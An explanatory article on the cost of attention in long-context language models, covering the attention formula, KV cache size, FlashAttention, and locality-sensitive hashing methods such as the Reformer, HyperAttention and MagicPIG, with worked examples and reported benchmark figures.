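# Sub-quadratic attention and the cost of long-context language models

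## Why does attention cost grow with the square of the context?

Sub-quadratic attention is a family of methods for running language models on long texts without comparing every token with every earlier token. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The number of tokens a model can use at once is its context length, n. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, and a large software project can contain millions.

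Almost all current language models are transformers, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, and attention moves information between tokens. In standard, or dense, attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

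### The attention formula, worked by hand

For each token, a layer computes three vectors, which are just lists of numbers. The query encodes what the token needs from the rest of the text. The key is the label that other tokens' queries get compared with, and the value is the content the token passes on. Vaswani and colleagues combined them like this:

softmax(QKᵀ / √dₕ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one token per row, and dₕ is the number of entries in a single query or key (many papers write plain d). The product QKᵀ is an n-by-n grid of scores, one for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V takes a weighted average of the values. Dividing by √dₕ keeps the scores from growing as dₕ increases. "Attention Is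 All You Need" suggests that without this division, softmax may end up in a region where the gradients that drive training are tiny.

In this example, the four tokens "Ana lent Tom her" have invented vectors of length four. The first number in a key marks a person and the second marks a woman, though the dimensions of a trained model rarely have such clear meanings. The query of "her" is (2, 2, 0, 0).

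| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.61 | (10, 0) |
| lent | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| Tom | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.22 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials of the four scores are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so Ana's weight is 7.39 / 12.11 = 0.61. The output for "her" is (6.1, 2.2), mostly Ana's value with some of Tom's mixed in.

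That one token needed four comparisons. A mask removes the scores of later tokens so that the model can't use them, which means "Ana" needs one comparison, "lent" two and "Tom" three, for a total of ten. Eight tokens need 36 comparisons, and n tokens need n(n+1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n. A thousand tokens need about half a million comparisons, and a million tokens need about 500 billion. Every layer repeats these comparisons in several heads, which are copies of the operation that run side by side on shorter vectors. The original transformer split a width of 512 into eight heads of 64.

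### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

How much those comparisons slow the model down depends on whether it is in prefill or decode. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and during decode, it generates the answer one token at a time.

Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, usually measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The processor loads a block of keys once and uses it for many queries, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Prefill time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, which is quadratic in the context length.

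During decode, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the KV cache, because they never change. Each step computes one new query, key and value and scores the new query against all the stored keys, so the arithmetic per step grows only in proportion to n. But the processor has to fetch the whole cache from memory for every token it generates, which is slow. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Tejinder Singh (2026) works this out for Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 295 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. Attention in decode does only about one FLOP per byte with 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

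Serving many users at once solves this problem for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a chip can read each weight once and apply it to every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the batch size at which reading weights and doing arithmetic take equally long. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, it is again about 295. Batching doesn't help with the cache, because each user has a different one, so doubling the users doubles the amount of cache to read.

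The work of decoding also grows quadratically with output length. Each step reads a slightly longer cache than the last, so generating T tokens after a prompt of S tokens takes about TS + T²/2 token-reads in total. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, gives this growth for dense decoding. The T² term matters for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

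Then there is the space the cache takes up. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × dₕ × n × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers stores 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes per token. A million tokens need about 246 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one user's cache would fill three of these chips and spill onto a fourth, before anyone has found room for the weights. If the model has 64 query heads, reading that cache takes 73 milliseconds of one H100's memory bandwidth for each new token, while the attention arithmetic would take about 2 milliseconds at full speed.

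This example already includes the most common way to save memory, grouped-query attention, which lets several query heads share one key-value head. In the original design, every query head had its own key-value head, so with 64 query heads the 246 GB above would be nearly 2 TB. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced grouped-query attention in *GQA* (2023). They converted an existing Google model, T5-XXL, to eight key-value heads and trained it further with 5 percent of the original training compute. Time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, and the average score over summarization, translation and question answering went from 47.2 to 47.1. A single key-value head for all queries was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but scored 46.6.

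*PackKV* (2025), a paper on cache compression, puts the cache of the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama 2 at 50 GB for 100,000 tokens, compared with 14 GB for its weights. That is about 500 KB per token. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports the same figure for Llama-3.1-405B, which is nearly sixty times larger but keeps its cache down by sharing key-value heads. Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, goes further and stores one compressed vector per token in each layer. By Singh's count, that brings DeepSeek-V2 down to about 69 KB per token. With any of these designs, the cache still doubles when the text doubles. Sharing key-value heads also doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the model still evaluates every query head for every token, as *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) points out.

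### When attention outweighs the rest of the model

Attention's quadratic term can be harmless if it starts out small enough relative to the work of applying the model's weights. The comparison here is for a dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token) with L layers and width d.

Each layer has four d-by-d matrices that produce the queries, keys, values and output of attention, and two feed-forward matrices of size d by 4d. That is 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the weights require 24Ld² FLOPs per token across all L layers.

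In attention, scoring one query against one key takes 2d FLOPs across all heads, and adding the matching value to the average takes another 2d. The last token of a text has n keys to process in each of the L layers, which takes 4Ldn FLOPs. Tokens near the start require almost none, and the average per token over the text is half as much, 2Ldn.

Setting 24Ld² equal to 2Ldn gives n = 12d. At a width of 8,192, attention takes as much compute as the weights when the context reaches about 98,000 tokens. For the last token alone, the two are equal at 6d, or about 49,000 tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the same count to justify leaving attention out of their compute estimates, because their contexts were 1,024 tokens, far below 12d for most of their models. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also left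 it out because it was typically less than 10 percent of the total.

Other sources get other multiples of d, mostly because they count operations differently. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) counts all n keys for every token, which gives 6d. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers who worked at Google DeepMind, gives 8d, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model. It also omits the halving, but it assumes three feed-forward matrices per layer where the count above has two. Anyone quoting a crossover should therefore state which convention it uses. The crossover also rises with the width of the model, so attention becomes a burden at shorter contexts in small models.

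Mixture-of-experts models reach the crossover at shorter contexts than dense models of the same width. They replace the single feed-forward block with many smaller experts and send each token through only a few. This reduces the work of applying weights but leaves the work of attention unchanged. The crossover lies where n equals the number of weights used per token divided by Ld. Suppose each token passes through experts with a quarter of the feed-forward weights in the dense example, or 2d² per layer instead of 8d². Adding 4d² for the attention matrices gives 6d², so the crossover drops from 12d to 6d, or from 98,000 tokens to 49,000. Even if the experts required no computation, the attention matrices would keep the crossover at 4d. Attention's share therefore depends heavily on the configuration, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Aditya Singh, 2026) also stresses. A percentage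 from one model shouldn't be applied to another.

These figures count arithmetic, so they apply mainly to prefill and training. Attention's share of a whole training run is a separate matter, since models do much of their training on shorter texts. In decode, the comparison is between the bytes in the weights and the bytes in the cache. The example model has about 48 billion weights, which take up 97 GB at 16 bits. A single user's cache outgrows that at around 390,000 tokens. Ten users in a batch share the weights but not the caches, so their combined caches outgrow the weights at around 39,000 tokens each.

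### FlashAttention, the method to beat

For years, programs computed attention by calculating the whole n-by-n grid of scores, writing it to the GPU's main memory, reading it back to apply softmax, writing out the resulting weights, and reading those back to average the values. Moving this data between memory and the processor took most of the running time.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the full grid of attention scores. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast on-chip memory, and finishes all the work on one block before loading the next. Softmax weights depend on the total of a whole row, so FlashAttention keeps two running numbers per query: the largest score so far, and the sum of the exponentials of the scores after subtracting that maximum. It rescales its earlier results when a new block arrives.

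The Ana example shows that the method is exact, apart from ordinary rounding. The first block holds "Ana" and "lent", with scores 2 and 0, so its largest score is 2 and its sum is 1 + e⁻² = 1.135. The second block holds "Tom" and "her", with scores 1 and 0, so its largest score is 1 and its sum is 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368. Merging them means multiplying the second sum by e⁻¹, because its largest score is one lower, and adding the result to the first sum, which gives 1.135 + 0.503 = 1.638. Ana's weight is 1 / 1.638 = 0.61, the same as before.

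For training, FlashAttention also discards the intermediate weights and recomputes them when needed, which adds arithmetic. On the mid-sized GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues measured 75.2 billion FLOPs, against 66.6 billion for the standard program. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a nearly sixfold speedup.

After this result, an approximate method had to outperform a very fast exact program to be worth using. Many earlier approximations had cut FLOPs to a linear or near-linear count but still ran no faster than standard attention, which Dao and colleagues blamed on memory traffic that the designers had ignored. FlashAttention was faster than every approximation they tested up to 512 tokens, but some approximations began to overtake it past about a thousand. A method that skips comparisons also takes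 time to decide which ones to skip, whether by hashing or in some other way, and it has to save more time than that to beat the exact program.

The exact program has also kept getting faster. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reaches up to 1,613 trillion FLOPs per second on Nvidia's B200 chip, 71 percent of the theoretical maximum, so further improvements on that chip can add at most a factor of 1.4. Much of the work went into exponentials, because the B200 does matrix arithmetic about twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster, which had made softmax a bottleneck. The new version computes some of the exponentials with polynomials on other parts of the chip. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports speeds 7.3 percent higher than FlashAttention-4's on average,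 but 1.5 percent lower on the masked forward pass, which prefill uses.

None of these versions changes the number of comparisons. FlashAttention's extra memory grows only in proportion to n, but its FLOPs and memory traffic still grow with n², although the multiplier for memory traffic is much smaller than before. During decoding, it still has to read the whole cache.

### A smaller constant or a slower growth rate

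Some improvements to attention reduce the resources it uses by a constant factor at every length. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache this way, and FlashAttention reduces memory traffic. Others lower the power of n, so their advantage keeps growing as the text gets longer. Only these are sub-quadratic, though press coverage of new models often conflates the two kinds.

The table shows this calculation for the example model, which has 60 layers and a width of 8,192. It ignores the small saving in weights from sharing key-value heads. The two middle rows are hypothetical methods. One does a tenth of dense attention's arithmetic at every length. The other does as much arithmetic as dense attention at 10,000 tokens, and beyond that its arithmetic grows as n to the power 1.5.

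| | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the weights to the prompt (10¹⁵ FLOPs) | 0.97 | 9.7 | 97 |
| Dense attention over the prompt (10¹⁵ FLOPs) | 0.10 | 9.8 | 983 |
| Attention, ten times smaller constant (10¹⁵ FLOPs) | 0.01 | 1.0 | 98 |
| Attention, growth as n^1.5 (10¹⁵ FLOPs) | 0.10 | 3.1 | 98 |
| KV cache, stored and read for each new token (GB) | 2.5 | 25 | 246 |

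The method with the smaller constant uses less compute at every length up to a million tokens, where the two are equal. At ten million tokens the other method uses about a third as much, and the gap keeps widening. A buyer can therefore learn little from the term "sub-quadratic" alone, and also needs to know where the curves cross and whether anyone runs texts that long. A method that cuts compute tenfold but still grows quadratically can easily be the better product at 100,000 tokens, though it will reach the same compute limit once the context is a little over three times longer (the square root of ten).

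The label "sub-quadratic" is also often applied to methods that are still quadratic. The blog post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* argues that nearly all the methods that work well in leading models are quadratic as implemented. If a model uses sub-quadratic attention in three quarters of its layers and dense attention in the rest, its quadratic term is a quarter as large but still grows with n². *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about methods that read only a few keys but score every key to choose them. Both kinds of method still save computation.

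The tenfold cut in attention arithmetic reduces the total arithmetic for a prompt by less than tenfold, because the arithmetic for the weights stays the same. At a million tokens, the total falls by a factor of 5.5, and at 100,000 tokens by a factor of 1.8. At 10,000 tokens, even eliminating attention arithmetic entirely would save only 9 percent.

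## How does locality-sensitive hashing cut the cost?

Softmax usually gives most of the weight to a few high-scoring keys. In "Ana lent Tom her", Ana and Tom together hold 83 percent of it. A program that skipped the other two tokens and rescaled the weights would output (7.3, 2.7) for "her" instead of (6.1, 2.2). In a long text, a much larger share of the keys can be skipped. In *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025) found that 256 keys held most of the weight in most heads of one of Meta's Llama 3 models with 100,000 tokens of context. Their count leaves out the first token and the most recent ones, which score highly almost regardless of what the text is about. The exception was the first layer, where the weight was spread much more evenly.

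Attention resembles an older problem, nearest-neighbor search, in which a program finds the vectors in a database that are closest to a query vector. In attention, the keys serve as the database. Search programs avoid comparing the query with every vector, often by sorting the vectors into buckets in advance and searching only the promising buckets.

Nearest-neighbor search doesn't match attention exactly. A search returns a short list, while softmax gives every key at least some weight. Attention also ranks keys by dot product, which favors long vectors, while most search methods rank by distance or angle. A third mismatch, which turned out to matter a lot, is that a layer computes queries and keys with different weight matrices, so a query may lie far from the keys it matches best.

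Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) can make the buckets using a random function that tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. The program hashes all the tokens, then compares each query only with the keys in its bucket.

### The Reformer, step by step

In *Reformer*, Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020) built a transformer around locality-sensitive hashing. Their model computes queries and keys with the same matrix, then scales each key to length one. A token's key therefore points in the same direction as its query, and both land in the same bucket. Without the shared matrix, a bucket could contain many queries and no keys.

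The hash function is

h(x) = argmax([xR; −xR])

where R is a matrix of random numbers with dₕ rows and half as many columns as there are buckets. The product xR holds the dot product of x with each random column. The square brackets append the same numbers with their signs flipped, and argmax returns the position of the largest entry, which is the bucket number. With two columns there are four buckets. If xR is (0.9, −0.3), the full list is (0.9, −0.3, −0.9, 0.3) and x goes into bucket 1. A vector in a similar direction might give (0.8, −0.5) and land in bucket 1 too, while the exact opposite of x goes into bucket 3. Only the direction of a vector affects its bucket, because doubling its length doubles every entry in the list.

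The program then sorts the tokens by bucket, and by position within each bucket. Since buckets vary in size and GPUs work best on equal blocks, it cuts the sorted list into chunks of equal length. It compares each query with the keys in its own chunk and the previous chunk, and discards any pair from different buckets. Kitaev and colleagues made the chunks twice as long as the average bucket. Pairs from a bucket that straddles two chunks are then usually still compared, but a bucket longer than a chunk can lose some of its pairs.

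Sorting scrambles the order of the text, so the program keeps each token's original position and uses it to mask out keys from later positions. It also masks out the token's own key, unless there is nothing else to attend to, because with shared queries and keys that key would almost always score highest. Finally, the program puts the outputs back in their original order.

Two similar vectors can still fall on opposite sides of a bucket boundary. To catch such pairs, the Reformer repeats the procedure with a new random R each time and combines the results, counting each pair only once. If a single round misses a particular key with probability q, then r independent rounds all miss it with probability q^r. Eight rounds reduce a miss rate of 50 percent to 0.4 percent, but a miss rate of 90 percent only to 43 percent, so they still often miss keys at a wide angle to the query.

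Each round adds another hash, another sort and another set of comparisons. For a text of 65,536 tokens with chunks of 64, the program compares each query with 128 keys per round, so eight rounds take 65,536 × 128 × 8, or about 67 million comparisons. Dense attention takes 4.3 billion, which is 64 times as many, or 32 times as many if it skips the half that the mask removes. Eight rounds take 1,024 comparisons per token, and dense attention that skips the masked half averages fewer than that in texts shorter than about 2,000 tokens, so hashing doesn't reduce the number of comparisons in those texts.

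The count of 67 million also leaves out the hashing. With chunks of 64, this text needs 2,048 buckets, so R has 1,024 columns, and each round takes 1,024 dot products per token to find the bucket. Over eight rounds that is 537 million dot products, eight times the number of comparisons. A longer text needs more buckets and therefore more columns, so with the hash as written above and a fixed chunk size, the work of hashing grows with n². In this example, it is an eighth of the dense count.

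Combining smaller hashes solves this. A hash with 32 buckets and another with 64 give 2,048 combinations from only 16 + 32 = 48 columns, which reduces the 537 million to 25 million. In the extreme case, each column contributes only a plus or minus sign, so 11 columns are enough for 2,048 buckets. Doubling the number of buckets then takes one more column, which fits the n log n growth that Kitaev and colleagues give for their method.

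### How well the Reformer worked

Kitaev and colleagues first tested hashing on a copying task. The model received a random sequence of 511 symbols and had to reproduce it, which meant finding each symbol 512 positions back. A one-layer transformer with dense attention does this perfectly. The table shows four models' accuracy, in percent, when the researchers changed the number of hashing rounds after training.

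| Trained with | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 52.5 | 76.9 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 1 round | 77.9 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| 2 rounds | 86.8 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 4 rounds | 91.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100 |

The models trained with hashing follow the q^r rule closely. The model trained with one round has an error rate of 22.1 percent when run with one round. Squaring that gives 4.9 percent for two rounds, close to the measured 5.2 percent. The model trained with dense attention departs from the rule. Its error rate is 47.5 percent with one round, which should fall to about 0.3 percent with eight, but the measured rate is 5.2 percent. This is probably because some of its matching queries and keys are separated by such wide angles that nearly every round misses them, whereas training with hashing moves matching vectors closer together. When the hash-trained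 models are run with dense attention, their accuracy is only 0.8 percent, no better than guessing among 127 symbols.

Copying suits hashing well, since each prediction depends on a single key. To test on real data, the researchers used enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia dump, in pieces of 65,536 tokens. A 12-layer Reformer reached 1.19 bits per byte (the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte using the model's predictions; lower is better), and 1.05 after longer training and more tuning. They couldn't train a dense transformer of that size for comparison because it was too slow and needed too much memory. *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers* (Roy, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.99 for Transformer-XL, which works through the text in short segments and stores results from earlier ones, and 1.10 for a 24-layer model that attends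 only to nearby tokens. The Reformer's 1.05 is between the two, though the models differ in depth and training.

Kitaev and colleagues compared hashed attention directly with dense attention on ImageNet-64, a set of images that a model generates one color value at a time, in sequences of 12,288 tokens. Accuracy improved with each added round of hashing and almost matched that of dense attention at eight rounds. They also timed both kinds of attention at different sequence lengths while holding the total number of tokens in a batch constant. Dense attention slowed down as the sequences got longer, while hashed attention stayed at the same speed.

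The Reformer's memory savings come mostly from reversible layers, an earlier technique from image recognition, rather than from hashing. In Google's announcement of the model, Kitaev and Kaiser (2020) wrote that it could handle up to a million words on one accelerator with 16 GB of memory. That capacity depends on reversible layers. Training normally requires storing the intermediate results of every layer. A reversible layer keeps two sets of results and updates each by adding a function of the other, so the program can recover the earlier values by subtraction instead of storing them. The memory needed for intermediate results therefore doesn't grow with the number of layers. Reversible layers don't reduce the number of comparisons, however, and they help only during training.

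Kitaev and colleagues tested reversible layers on English-to-German translation, leaving out hashing because the sentences were shorter than 128 tokens. The reversible model scored 27.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 27.3 for the original transformer. Hashing reduced the arithmetic, but it wasn't needed to avoid storing the n-by-n grid in memory. The researchers' own dense baseline avoided this by computing attention for one query at a time, which takes memory proportional only to n.

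### A reproduction that fell short

Volunteers from the fast.ai community rebuilt the Reformer from the paper. Their report, *Reformer Reproducibility*, confirms that the speed of hashed attention doesn't depend on sequence length and that the model needs less memory. But the volunteers couldn't match the accuracy of a standard transformer.

Hashing did fairly well in their tests. On enwik8, its training loss came very close to that of dense attention with more hashing rounds, though errors on new text were slightly larger. The other changes to the model mainly caused the problems. Reversible layers worsened results by 0.11 bits per character, and models with shared queries and keys, which hashing in the Reformer relies on, did worse than ordinary ones. On the copying task, standard transformers learned to copy within seven or eight passes through the data. Of five otherwise identical runs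 with shared queries and keys, only one succeeded, after about 200 passes.

Their copying results also differed from the original ones. A model trained with four rounds of hashing still reached 99.7 percent accuracy, but a model trained with dense attention dropped to between 1.4 and 4.6 percent when they switched hashing on. Kitaev and colleagues had measured 52.5 to 94.8 percent in that case.

The volunteers had about 1,600 GPU hours and ran each experiment on a single GPU. They trained most of their enwik8 models on 4,096 tokens instead of 65,536 and for less time, and they acknowledge that they may have undertrained them. Even so, the failure suggests that the method was hard to use in practice. Hashed attention took them more than 200 lines of code, against about 30 for the dense version, and results varied with the random seed and the learning rate.

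### Why it did not become standard

GPUs handle buckets of unequal size inefficiently. The Reformer's equal chunks only partly solve this, because they waste comparisons on small buckets and miss pairs from large ones. Sorting is also inefficient because a bucket's tokens come from all over the text. In every head and every round, the program has to collect their vectors from scattered places in memory and later put the results back.

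Roy and colleagues measured how grouping similar tokens affects training speed, using small images of 3,072 tokens. Dense attention ran at 5.6 training steps per second, and attention to the nearest 512 tokens ran at 9.0. When half the heads in eight of the twelve layers instead used 512 tokens grouped by similarity, the speed fell to 5.1, below that of dense attention. Picking the tokens at random gave 5.4, so most of the slowdown seems to come from handling scattered tokens rather than from finding similar ones.

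Adding hashing to an existing model also means dealing with the mismatch between queries and keys. In one head of a Llama 3 model, Mazaré and colleagues found that queries and keys formed separate clouds on opposite sides of the origin, so almost all their dot products were negative. An angular hash will rarely put such a query and key in the same bucket, even when that key is the best match available. The Reformer avoids this by sharing queries and keys, but this requires training the model that way from the start.

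The random hash also does not depend on the data, so it divides all directions about equally even if most keys lie in a narrow range of them. Mazaré and colleagues found that LSH needs many more hash tables to compensate, which uses a lot of memory and leaves little overall gain in pretrained models.

Hashing also had to compete with exact attention, which FlashAttention soon made much faster. Few people needed hashing in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues were then training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, a length at which eight rounds of hashing take more comparisons than dense attention.

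### Learned clusters and HyperAttention

The Routing Transformer of Roy and colleagues replaces the random buckets with learned ones. It keeps k centers, each a vector with as many dimensions as a key, and assigns each query and key to the nearest center. During training, each center moves slowly toward the average of the vectors assigned to it, in a version of k-means. Before assigning the vectors, the model scales them to roughly equal length so that the nearest vector is also the one with the largest dot product.

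Comparing n tokens with k centers takes nk dot products, and comparing each query with the n/k keys in its cluster takes another n²/k. The total is smallest when k is √n, at 2n^1.5. For 65,536 tokens, that means 256 clusters of 256 tokens and about 34 million dot products, fewer than the Reformer's 67 million. But doubling the text multiplies this total by 2.8, while the Reformer's only doubles.

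Each cluster contains the √n tokens closest to its center, which keeps the clusters equal in size. Some tokens therefore belong to several clusters and others to none. For text, the model also shares queries and keys, as the Reformer does.

On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the Routing Transformer reached a perplexity of 15.8, compared with 18.3 for Transformer-XL and 19.8 for a model with only local attention. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better. On ImageNet-64, the Routing Transformer scored 3.43 bits per color value, and Roy and colleagues reported 3.65 for the Reformer. They credit learned clusters for the difference, but they don't give the depth of the Reformer model. Many models in the Reformer paper had only three layers, while the Routing Transformer had 24.

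The same experiments suggest that models should use similarity-based attention sparingly. On the small images, dense attention scored 2.983 and local attention 3.009. Adding clusters to half the heads in eight layers improved the local score to 2.971, though the lead over dense attention could be noise. With clusters in every head of every layer, the score worsened to 3.400. For long books, Roy and colleagues used clusters in only two heads of the last two layers.

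*HyperAttention* (Han, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) returned to random hashing but no longer needed shared queries and keys. Its hash numbers the buckets so that neighboring buckets hold similar vectors. The method sorts the queries and keys separately by bucket number, then pairs the first block of queries with the first block of keys, the second with the second, and so on. Most of the large scores should fall inside these blocks. To estimate the scores outside them, the method also compares every query with the same random sample of keys. Each block and the sample contained 256 keys, whatever the length of the text.

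HyperAttention's running time grows almost linearly with sequence length under certain assumptions about how the attention weights are distributed. Without a causal mask, it ran up to 54 times as fast as FlashAttention on a single layer with 131,072 tokens. It makes 1/256 as many comparisons at that length, so sorting, copying and other overhead took away about four fifths of the theoretical speedup.

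Language models need the mask, but sorting by similarity mixes up earlier and later tokens. Han and colleagues therefore split the text in half. All the tokens in the first half come before those in the second, so attention from the second half to the first needs no mask and the fast method applies. Each half still has to attend to itself, so the program keeps splitting it in the same way until the pieces are shorter than 4,096 tokens, then computes attention within each piece exactly. With this procedure, the speedup fell to a factor of 5.4.

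They also replaced the last layers of ChatGLM2-6B, an existing Chinese-English model, with HyperAttention and ran it on 32,768 tokens without retraining. Attention became about 50 percent faster, and perplexity rose from 5.6 to 6.3. Replacing all 28 layers made attention 2.3 times as fast but pushed perplexity up to about 12. On the tasks of the LongBench test, each of which has its own scale, the scores were:

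| Layers replaced | Questions about one document | Synthetic tasks | Summarization | Code completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 53.1 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 72.3 | 82.0 | 52.5 | 102.1 |
| 14 | 71.3 | 80.0 | 52.1 | 92.1 |
| 21 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 50.9 | 82.6 |
| 28 | 27.1 | 8.3 | 46.3 | 73.7 |

Summaries held up well because they draw on the whole text, so losing a few keys does little harm. Answering a question can depend on one sentence, which the model can't use if the hash misses it. For question answering, a 2.3-fold speedup does not justify losing two thirds of the score.

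The 2026 review *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* names two weaknesses of the method: the hash can miss blocks with large scores, and estimates from random samples improve only slowly as the sample grows. *Efficient Attention via Pre-Scoring* (2025) tries to fix the first by ranking the keys in advance and running HyperAttention on the best ones. However, its lowest perplexity, 8.31, came with the ranking switched off, and the paper attributes that result to a change in how the program handled blocks.

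### Hashing the KV cache

More recent work applies hashing to decoding, where reading the cache takes most of the time. Sorting is less of a problem there, because the program can hash each key once, store the result, and look up one new query at a time.

In *MagicPIG*, Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024) use the hash to draw a random sample of keys instead of searching for the highest-scoring ones. They argue that attention is often less concentrated than it looks. In some layers, the top 20 percent of tokens held only 70 to 80 percent of the attention weight, and the first token accounted for much of the apparent concentration. Keeping only the highest-scoring keys worked well for finding a fact in a long text but badly for finding its most frequent words, even when the program identified those keys exactly.

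Their hash uses only signs. A random direction gives two vectors the same sign with probability p = 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. K directions form one hash code, so the two codes match with probability p^K. With L independent tables, at least one matches with probability

1 − (1 − p^K)^L

This is the q^r rule again, with q = 1 − p^K and r = L, except that MagicPIG requires a match in two tables, which makes the selection stricter. With K = 10 and L = 150, it selects a key at 45 degrees to the query almost every time, one at 60 degrees about 74 percent of the time, and one at 90 degrees about 1 percent of the time. It then divides each selected key's weight by its chance of selection. If a key at 90 degrees is selected, its weight is multiplied by about 100 to account for similar keys that weren't.

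Chen and colleagues also encountered the mismatch between queries and keys, which pointed in nearly opposite directions in their models. They solved it by subtracting the average key from every key before hashing. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same. Without the subtraction, the hash selected fewer than 0.1 percent of the keys, and accuracy on retrieval tasks dropped to almost zero.

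On RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88.7 with dense attention and 86.4 with MagicPIG at 2 percent of the attention arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its score fell from 77.6 to 72.7. The 2 percent doesn't include hashing the query, which takes 1,500 dot products. That adds nearly 5 percent of dense attention's arithmetic at 16,000 tokens but less than 1 percent at 96,000. The omission matters less in decode than it would in prefill, because arithmetic is rarely the bottleneck in decode.

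The system keeps the cache and the hash tables in main memory and computes attention on the CPU. It generated 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens per second as dense attention, depending on the hardware. Part of that gain comes from moving the cache off the GPU, which leaves room for more than 12 times as many users at once.

Mazaré and colleagues instead learn the buckets. They cluster keys from sample texts into 1,024 groups in advance and train a small classifier to predict which groups contain the keys that matter for a given query. A query and a key can therefore share a bucket without being similar, because each is assigned by its own rule. Llama models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The researchers form the groups from keys that haven't yet been rotated, since the rotation would put identical content in different buckets. On texts of 100,000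 to 500,000 tokens, their program typically read a twentieth of the keys but cut attention time by only 60 percent compared with FlashAttention-2.

An ordinary hash table only records whether a key is in the query's bucket, so a key that narrowly misses the bucket counts the same as one pointing in the opposite direction. *SOCKET* (Joshi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still assigns each key to one bucket per table, but spreads the query over all the buckets, with higher probabilities for closer ones. A key's score is the sum of its buckets' probabilities over all the tables, scaled by the length of its value vector. With 60 tables of 10 bits each, SOCKET scored 85 on a hard selection of RULER tasks, while ordinary hashing with the same tables scored 10. Ordinary hashing caught up when it used 500 tables of 2 bits, which took more than four times the memory and time.

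In their comparison, MagicPIG averaged 33.9 on Llama-3.1-8B with 32,000 tokens when reading 2% of the keys, while SOCKET scored 75.7 and dense attention 86.4. Chen and colleagues had reported 88.9 for MagicPIG with the same model, length and budget, against 91.5 for dense attention. The harder tasks can't explain all of the difference between the two teams' results. A loss of 52 points on six RULER tasks would lower the average over all 13 by about 24 points, but Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.6. The two teams must have set up MagicPIG differently. Chen and colleagues, for instance, left two layers dense and always kept the first four and the last 64 tokens.

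Other groups train the hash. *Spotlight Attention* (2025) found that training helped only a little when the hash divided the space with flat planes, as LSH does, so it used a small neural network instead. *DASH-KV* (2026) learns one hash for queries and another for keys, and counts the bits in which the two codes differ. These trained hashes are close to the trained indexers in current models.

Most of these decode methods reduce reading only by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the length of the text. With fixed settings, MagicPIG selects about the same share of the keys at any length, so doubling the text doubles the reading. Reading also doubles when a method opens a fixed number of clusters out of 1,024. SOCKET scores every key, reading about 600 bits for each instead of the 4,096 in a full key and value. That limits the reduction in memory traffic to about sevenfold,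 and in tests SOCKET decoded up to about 1.5 times as fast as FlashAttention. More buckets would slow the growth in reading, but they would also separate similar vectors more often, so the program would need more tables or have to open more buckets per query.

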